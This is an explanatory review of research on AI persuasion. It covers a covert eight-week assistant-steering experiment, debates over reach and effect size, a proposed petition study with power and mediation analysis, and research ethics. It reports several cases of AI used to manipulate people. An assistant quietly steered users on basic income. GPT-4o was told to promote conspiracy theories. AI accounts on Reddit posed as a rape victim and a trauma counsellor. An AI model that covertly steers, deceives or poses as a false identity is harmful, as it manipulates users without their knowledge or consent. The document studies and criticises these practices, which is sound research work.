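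The separate questions are more relevant to the difference between beliefs and attitudes. The table shows how many standard deviations (SD) answers moved towards the assistant's side.

| | During the test | 3 weeks later | 8 weeks later | 9 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much social media harms young people's mental health | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Scientists agree that it is harmful | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
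| Under-16s should be banned from it | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| All five questions combined | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

People became less convinced that social media does harm and that scientists think it does, but their support for a ban hardly moved, and none of the changes in that support was statistically significant. The assistant seems to have changed people's beliefs without much effect on their support for a policy that might follow from them. Alternatively, support may have held steady because the conversation was about mental health, and people have other reasons for wanting a ban, such as bullying or strangers. By nine weeks, the combined effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

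### What users noticed

Compared with users of the ordinary assistant, users of the steered one were less willing to keep using it and to recommend it to a friend, by 0.11 SD on each measure. They also found it slightly more biased. These differences only just reached statistical significance.

The steered group's behaviour did not change detectably. They sent an average of 4 fewer messages each over the eight weeks, with an interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more, and trusted the platform as much as everyone else. But the researchers were paying for ten conversations a week, which gave people a reason to stay with an assistant they liked a little less. In an open market, they could switch for free. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that being able to switch protects users, because a company that steers more often or more forcefully risks driving them away. The argument is weaker where people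 have no good alternative, or where every assistant leans the same way.

### Does familiarity add to an assistant's influence?

Four weeks may be too short for people to come to rely on an assistant, and a chatbot that someone has used for years could be more persuasive. In the field experiment, steering had a larger effect on people who had trusted the platform beforehand (0.060 SD) than on those who had not (0.021 SD). This hints that trust may make people easier to persuade, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

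Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial of relationship advice from a chatbot separates the effects of familiarity from those of personalisation. One version of the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, another received a summary of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful with every session, at about the same rate in all three versions.

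Personalisation had some narrower effects. People whose chatbot used the questionnaire were at first less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary version, but this gap had roughly halved by the fifth day. The rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. After the last session, participants listed unusual uses for a household object, with suggestions from the AI. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions accepted more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. The results on revealed information and plausible suggestions are tentative because Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of outcomes they tested.

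The growing closeness needs more caution than the comparison between versions because every participant used a chatbot, so no group shows how the answers would have changed without one. Answering the same questions for five days could also change the answers by itself. Trusting an adviser about relationships is also different from adopting its politics. The month-long ChatGPT trial did find that people became more willing to confide in AI, but that is a preference about the assistant itself, and users get first-hand evidence about the assistant from each conversation.

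In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians talk with one of four models once a week for four weeks, always about the same topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation). After each conversation, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments from 1 to 100 and said how much the conversation had changed their view. Their convictions stayed largely stable.

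The study's set-up may have helped keep opinions stable. Participants started by writing at least 50 words on their own position, which could commit them to it. The chat window then offered ready-made challenges they could send to the model, such as asking whether it was sure. The study also had no control group that skipped the conversations, so it can't show whether opinions would have moved anyway.

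The "only" in the title goes further than the evidence. Carrillo and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more, and who were more agreeable and outgoing, reported more change. A statistical model based on such traits and on how people engaged with the chats accounted for 34% of the variation in reported change. But an agreeable person may report more change out of politeness. The study measured how much people said the AI had changed their minds, and such reports are more easily swayed by what participants think the researchers want than before-and-after ratings are. The study's measure of generosity has a similar weakness, because participants divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

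### The case that reach is the bottleneck

Several writers think that results like these will hold for AI persuasion in general. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting people's attention is harder. A model can produce arguments for almost nothing, but a campaign still has to pay to reach voters. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with that expense included, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning.

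*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the argument more generally. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. If a dull advert changed the minds of 1% of a million viewers and a brilliant one changed the minds of 3% of 10,000, the dull advert would change 10,000 minds and the brilliant one 300.

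Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% of the people targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of them stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 10,000 targeted voters, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. Even if support among all 170 people had shifted by 21 percentage points, as it did in the open chat about basic income, the campaign would have gained about 36 supporters.

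The rest of Tadepalli's evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, with Republicans responsible for about 90% of the spending, and polls then underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This shows little about conversations, because an AI-generated advert is still an advert. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done worse without the adverts. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. But those operations had to build an audience from nothing, while the company behind a popular assistant already has one.

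Relevant conversations are scarce for such a company. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla cite an analysis by Anthropic of US conversations with its assistant, Claude, in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in 0.01%. Politics, policy and social issues more broadly came up in 5.75%.

Shares of conversations make exposure look rarer than it is, however, because each person has many conversations. The steered assistant mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations but reached 60% of people. They had about 65 conversations each, so if the mentions had fallen at random, the share of people reached would have been

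1 − (1 − 0.034)⁶⁵ ≈ 89%.

The real figure was lower because mentions clustered among people who kept returning to related subjects. By the same formula, if a subject comes up in 0.51% of conversations and each person has 65 conversations, it would come up at least once for at most about 28% of people. They are still a large minority, but they probably follow politics closely and are hard to persuade.

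### The case that small effects will grow or matter anyway

People who expect more influence can cite the experiments. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, an earlier version of the study of debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) concluded that their results had significant implications for political communication. Use is also growing outside the laboratory. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults reported using AI every day. If people bring more of their political questions to an assistant, it will have more chances to influence them.

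A determined company could also push harder than Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, who used only a written instruction, and a deliberately restrained one. In the large British experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%. If that gain carried over in full to quiet asides, and the assistant reached everyone instead of half its users, the average effect would roughly triple, from 0.034 to about 0.10 SD (0.034 / 0.51 × 1.51). That is still less than a third of the open chat's effect, and more frequent steering would be easier for users to notice.

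In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that experiments may understate what models can do because researchers have to behave ethically. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written by GPT-4o, their ratings placed it at about the 78th percentile of human writers on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, some posing as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, and these accounts reached the 98th percentile at actually changing minds.

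The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the lying added. The Zurich experiment shows an AI persuading people who, as far as they knew, were not in a paid study. But its audience had come to the forum looking for arguments, which removes the obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli emphasise. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's overall persuasiveness is between that of an average person and that of an average professional.

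Small effects could also decide close votes. In a hypothetical referendum with 10 million voters, 3 million use the same assistant, and half of those disagree with the company that runs it. If quiet steering wins over 1% of those 1.5 million people, as the estimate for the $1,500 payment suggests, 15,000 people switch sides. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin changes by 30,000 votes, or 0.3% of the total. Only a few referendums are that close.

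The calculation depends on a very uncertain estimate. The interval for that one-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true change in the margin could be zero or more than three times the estimate. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. But a company could try to shift opinion on many issues at once, and nobody has tested whether the effects would add up.

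*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is mostly sceptical, predicting that people will continue to see little political news whether or not they use AI. But it makes an exception for governments that control how AI is developed and can build their preferred account of events into it. Such influence would affect ordinary factual answers, including those people ask for, without needing an aside about a particular policy. Researchers would also struggle to compare the assistant with an unsteered one in a country where none is available.

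Outsiders who can use the assistant can look for steering without recruiting study participants. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla suggest regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political. Such an audit would measure how readily the assistant steers. To find out how many people the steering reaches, auditors would also need records of what users ask, which the companies hold.

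## Designing a study that can tell the explanations apart

The eight-week experiment measured how rarely people encounter an assistant's arguments in ordinary use. To find out how the arguments affect people who do encounter them, researchers need to control who receives which arguments. A single study could do that and include nearly all of the checks on whether a change of mind is sincere.

In both of their experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used a petition asking for seats in the UK parliament to match how people vote. Their persuasive conversations combined arguments with a request to sign. The study below uses the same petition but separates the arguments from the request.

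### Four conversations

UK adults first rate their support for the reform from 0 to 100 and answer some factual questions about elections. The researchers then sort them into small blocks of people with similar support and randomly assign the members of each block to different groups, so that every group starts with about the same share of supporters. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla did this with 158 blocks of 20 people. The four groups are:

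- Arguments: an AI makes the case for the reform, using accurate claims, and never mentions a petition.
- Bare request: an AI chats about recycling, then asks the person to sign the petition. If they ask why, it replies that it can't go into the reasons.
- Static text: the person reads the arguments that the AI gave to someone in the arguments group, and cannot reply.
- Unrelated chat: an AI chats about recycling and asks for nothing.

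The text has to come from the conversations. If the researchers wrote it separately, a difference between text and chat could just mean that one contained better arguments.

Researchers also need to read a sample of transcripts, because models don't always follow instructions. GPT-5.2 tried to argue for conspiracy theories in only 21% of the conversations where Costello and colleagues told it to. The main analysis should still count everyone in the group they were assigned to, because a model may refuse more often with some kinds of people than others, and dropping the refusals would then make the groups different.

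### What to measure, and when

Right after the conversation, participants answer the factual questions again, this time with a prize for accuracy. One question could be what share of seats Labour won in 2024 with 34% of the vote (the answer is 63%). Participants also rate their support for the reform again and, to measure their preferences, say how they would trade fair representation against stable government. Everyone sees the same petition, regardless of their answers. A random half see it before the questions and the rest see it after, because someone who has just rated the reform 80 out of 100 may feel obliged to sign.

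Six weeks later, the same people get a follow-up survey from a market research company, with its own consent form and opening questions about age and work to conceal its link to the study. At the end, they can give part of a £1 bonus to any of five campaign groups, including the Electoral Reform Society. The researchers receive only the total for each experimental group. People who have already signed the petition and can't sign it again can still donate.

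Using a real petition could distort the second survey. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, people who signed also agreed to receive emails from the campaign. If the group given the AI's arguments signs more often, it will also get more campaign emails over the next six weeks, and these could keep its support high after the AI's own effect has gone. The researchers would have to ask the campaign to hold its emails until the second survey is over.

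### What each explanation predicts

The table compares each group with the unrelated chat. Each column assumes that only one explanation is at work.

| | New belief | New preference | Compliance with the AI | Mobilised supporters | Demand effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments: paid factual answers | Better | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Arguments: support | Up | Up | Up | Same | Up |
| Arguments: signing | Up | Up | Up | Up, mostly among earlier supporters | Up |
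| Static text: support | Up | Up | Same | Same | Up |
| Bare request: signing | Same | Same | Up | Up, mostly among earlier supporters | Up |
| Six weeks later: support | Up, by less | Up, by less | Same | Same | Same |
| Six weeks later: private gifts | Up, by less | Up, by less | Same | Unclear | Same |

Several of these explanations look alike on most measures.

| Explanations | What both predict | What separates them |
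|---|---|---|
| New belief and new preference | Support rises, and some of the rise lasts | Paid factual answers, and asking for support again once everyone has the same facts |
| Compliance and demand effect | Support rises, then disappears in the concealed survey | Static text, which leaves no AI to please |
| Compliance and mobilised supporters | A bare request produces signatures | Support before the chat, and a petition link that nobody can trace to a person |
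| New belief that fades and demand effect | Text works, but nothing is left after six weeks | Paid factual answers, and an openly connected survey for a random half at six weeks |

The conclusions in the cells are uncertain because a small prize doesn't guarantee honest answers. An argument can also change a belief that none of the factual questions covers, and that change would look like a new preference.

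Real results will also mix the explanations, as in this invented example.

| Invented results | Arguments | Static text | Bare request | Unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid factual answers correct | 61% | 58% | 44% | 44% |
| Support, 0–100 | 63 | 59 | 50 | 50 |
| Signed the petition | 30% | 26% | 29% | 20% |
| Support six weeks later | 54 | 53 | 50 | 50 |
| Gave privately six weeks later | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

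Support rose by 13 points among people who chatted with the AI and by 9 among those who read the same arguments as text, so a wish to please the AI probably accounts for at most 4 points of the increase. Six weeks later, when a seemingly unrelated company asked the people who had chatted, they still reported 4 points more support, which is good evidence that some of them had changed their minds. The other 9 points of the original increase either faded or came from answers that were never sincere.

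Simply asking people to sign got almost as many signatures as giving them arguments, but it did not change support for the reform. The signers' earlier ratings of the reform indicate whether they supported it willingly or found it awkward to refuse.

### How many people the study needs

The number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here *d* is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect, and σ is the spread of the ratings. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from wanting 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* if it exists.

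The formula uses the spread in later ratings that remains after adjusting for each person's first rating. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and the first and later ratings correlate at 0.75, the adjusted spread is 30 × √(1 − 0.75²), or about 20 points, and the formula becomes roughly 6,280 / d².

| Difference to detect | People needed per group | Recruits per group if 70% return |
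|---|---|---|
| 12.9 points, the AI's immediate effect in the British policy studies | 38 | – |
| 4 points, about what was left after a month in an earlier British study | 393 | 561 |
| 1.9 points, what was left after 5 to 10 months | 1,740 | 2,485 |

Without the first rating, the spread would be 30 points and the sample size in the last row would be about 3,900 people per group before allowing for dropouts. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla adjusted for six earlier measures of attitudes to basic income, among other things. A rough calculation suggests that the adjustment halved their margin of error, about the same gain as quadrupling the sample.

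A team that planned only for the immediate effect might recruit 38 people per group and then follow them up. Even if everyone came back, the team would have about a 7% chance of detecting a remaining effect of 1.9 points. An estimate would have to be at least 9 points to be statistically significant, so if the team did detect the effect, it would report a figure nearly five times the true effect or larger.

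Four groups of 2,485 people make a sample of 9,940, almost exactly the size of the second petition experiment. That is enough to detect a difference in signing rates of about 3.4 percentage points. If supporters make up half the sample, detecting a difference between the effect on them and the effect on everyone else takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. With 9,940 people, the researchers could detect a gap of about 7 points between the two effects, which is enough to notice strong mobilisation but not a slightly larger effect on supporters.

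Researchers should publish this reasoning, including the effect size they planned to detect. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), simulations based on pilot data suggested that 750 quiz takers and 300 human persuaders would give a 90% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.27 SD. Readers can then see that a null result would be only weak evidence against an effect of 0.05 SD.

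The 70% return rate is a guess based on the British studies. The rate matters less than whether it is the same in every group. In the basic income experiment, 81% of each group answered the final survey, and the people who answered were similar across groups.

### Why it is hard to show that belief caused the action

Suppose the arguments improve people's factual answers and also lead more people to sign. We can then ask how much of the extra signing happened because of the new beliefs. Statisticians call this a question of *mediation*, with belief as the mediator.

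If people whose beliefs changed were more likely to sign, that wouldn't by itself show that the change in belief led them to sign. The researchers randomised only the conversation, so people who changed their minds may differ from the others in ways that also affect signing.

| Invented numbers | People | Changed their belief | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in politics | 400 | 320 (80%) | 200 (50%) |
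| Not interested | 600 | 60 (10%) | 90 (15%) |

Within each row, people signed at the same rate whether or not their belief had changed, so the new belief had no effect on signing. Yet across all rows, 44% of people who changed their belief signed (169 of 380), compared with 20% of everyone else (121 of 620). A researcher who looked only at those two percentages would conclude that changing people's beliefs more than doubles their chance of signing.

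Measuring interest in politics beforehand would fix the problem in this example, but people may differ in other ways that nobody thought to measure. The chat itself may also make some people angry. If anger changes both what they believe and whether they sign, the standard method can't adjust for it, even if the researchers measured it.

The difficulty goes deeper than missing data. Write Y(1, m) for whether a man would sign after hearing the arguments if his belief were *m*. Let M(1) be the belief he would hold after hearing the arguments and M(0) the belief he would hold after the unrelated chat. The part of the effect that runs through belief is

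Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

Nobody can observe the second term, which is whether he would sign if he had heard the arguments but still believed what he would have believed without them.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that researchers can still estimate the average of this quantity under an assumption called *sequential ignorability*. It requires random assignment, and also that among people in the same group with the same measured background, belief is unrelated to anything else that affects signing, as if beliefs had been assigned at random too. They acknowledge that this may often be too much to assume, and offer a way to calculate how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn the result. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*,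 showed that without the assumption, when belief and action are both yes-or-no measures, the range of effects compatible with the data always includes zero, however many people take part.

In their petition experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked people how much they had learned from the chat. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, average learning correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support but at −0.15 with the effect on signing. These correlations don't establish that learning changes attitudes without affecting action, because the researchers didn't randomise learning, and a conversation that teaches people more may also be more interesting or more flattering.

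The comparison of prompts is firmer because the prompts were randomised. Instructing the AI to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for random prompts, but signing rose by a similar amount with both, about 12 points with the facts prompt and 13 with random prompts. These results don't show whether the facts prompt changed attitudes by teaching people something.

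### Varying arguments and requests separately

Researchers can choose which participants get arguments and requests, but they can't directly control what participants believe. Adding a fifth group, which hears the arguments and then gets the request, lets the study cover every combination of the two.

| Invented signing rates | No request | Request | Effect of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 20% | 29% | 9 points |
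| Arguments | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Effect of the arguments | 10 points | 16 points | |

Every number in this table comes from comparing randomly assigned groups, so none depends on an assumption about who changed their mind. The AI's arguments and its request each increase signatures when used alone. Together they add 25 points, 6 more than the sum of their separate effects. With 2,485 people per group, the margin of error on those extra 6 points is about 3.6 points.

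The table can't show whether the arguments worked by changing beliefs or by making the subject feel urgent. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, suggest getting closer to an answer by controlling what people know. Their example is a survey about nominees to the US Supreme Court. If people rate Black and white nominees differently, they may be assuming that the Black nominee is a Democrat. So the researchers told a random part of the sample each nominee's party. This removed most of the effect of race, which suggests that the effect came mainly from assumptions about party.

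In the voting study, researchers could have a random half of each group read an official fact sheet about election results just before seeing the petition. Suppose the arguments raise signing by 10 percentage points among people without the sheet and by 4 among people with it. The 4-point effect remains when everyone has the same facts. Acharya and colleagues call the 6-point difference the *eliminated effect*.

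The 6 points may include an interaction as well as the share that works through belief. For example, a dry fact sheet might make the AI's arguments less rousing and people less keen to sign, without changing what they think is true. Some people also won't believe the sheet. The result is still useful because it can show a campaigner or regulator how much of the AI's influence would remain if people had accurate facts.

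### Consent and debriefing

This study would keep several things from its participants, including the AI's instructions and who is behind the second survey, but they could still give consent. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla warned people at the start that they might see persuasive information, without naming the subject, and then ran eight weeks of covert persuasion. Participants in the voting study could agree in advance that the researchers might withhold some details until the end and that other surveys they receive might be connected to the study. Afterwards, the researchers should tell them everything and let them withdraw their answers.

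Withholding information is also different from lying. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with debaters and canvassers without telling participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, but all participants had consented to take part in a study. The voting study would not require telling anyone anything false.

The hardest choice is when to debrief. If the researchers explain straight away that the AI was arguing one side, they may weaken the opinion they want to measure six weeks later. If they wait, participants spend six weeks with a view they got from a one-sided conversation. Waiting seems acceptable when the arguments are accurate and no election or referendum takes place before the debriefing. It should include the best case against the reform, because accurate claims can mislead. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only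 accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points, largely by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

A study that persuades people of a falsehood needs to correct it at once, even though this rules out a long follow-up. In the same team's experiments, people whose AI had argued for a conspiracy theory first read a notice that the AI might have invented evidence. They then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points after the persuasion and fell by 19.2 after the correction, ending nearly 6 points below where it started. One participant in a later experiment went from 49% to 99% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, then dropped to 10% after the correction.

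These corrections seem to work, but people gave their final rating just after learning that the AI had misled them, when it was obvious which answer the researchers wanted, so the ratings may not reflect what they believed. The persuasive chats had also raised belief in other conspiracy theories and trust in AI, while the correction addressed the particular claims the AI had made. A team that persuades people of something false should therefore also measure related beliefs, and repeat the measurements some weeks later.

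### The Reddit experiment

In the Reddit experiment that Linch cites, by contrast, users could not consent because nobody on the forum, r/ChangeMyView, knew about the experiment until it was over. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, AI accounts run by University of Zurich researchers posted 1,783 comments there over about four months. The researchers measured success in "deltas", symbols that users award to comments that changed or seriously challenged their view.

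Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers defended the study by saying that disclosing the AI would have made it unfeasible, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that they had checked every comment for harm. At first, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

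The need for realism doesn't justify what happened here, though it is a serious argument, since people who know they are in a study may be more guarded. The basic income experiment shows that researchers can study covert persuasion with consent, though with some loss of realism. Realism also did not require an AI to pose as a rape victim or as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that they had helped other researchers and were happy to do so when asked first.

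The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The researchers later apologised and decided not to publish.

Checking each comment for harm also misses harm to the forum, which depends on its members believing they are arguing with people. Someone who learns that a stranger's account of abuse came from a program may doubt the next one, even if it is true. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the released comments, argues that consent from individuals may not be enough when an experiment affects a whole community. It suggests that future guidelines include consulting the community, disclosing AI authorship and banning false identities.

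The secrecy also made the experiment less informative about belief. Users award deltas publicly, on a forum where doing so is good manners, so a delta could reflect a new belief, appreciation of an interesting point, or politeness. Because the users had not agreed to take part, the researchers could not ask them privately what they thought, or ask again a month later.

### Judging a published claim

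A good design can't protect a study from mistakes in the analysis. In 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the 2024 paper on conspiracy beliefs, which had reported an effect lasting two months. The researchers had found that their published analysis did not screen participants quite as the paper described, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. They report that a corrected analysis gives results of similar size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had also reproduced the findings in two separate experiments, which is better reassurance than a reanalysis of the same data.

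A reader who comes across a new claim about AI persuasion can ask:

1. Did real people take part, or did a language model play them?
2. Did the comparison group have an unrelated chat, read a one-sided leaflet, or do nothing at all?
3. Did the researchers measure belief, attitude and action separately, and did everyone get the same chance to act?
4. Could participants guess which answer the researchers wanted, and did anything in the study test whether that mattered?
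5. How large is the effect in points or percentages, and how wide is its margin of error?
6. When was the last measurement, how many people came back for it, and did the researchers compare the original groups?
7. If the claim is about *why* people changed, did the researchers randomise the supposed cause?
8. How many users would have a conversation like this outside the study?
9. Did the researchers publish their plan beforehand, list their departures from it, and release the data? Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, for example, list six departures.
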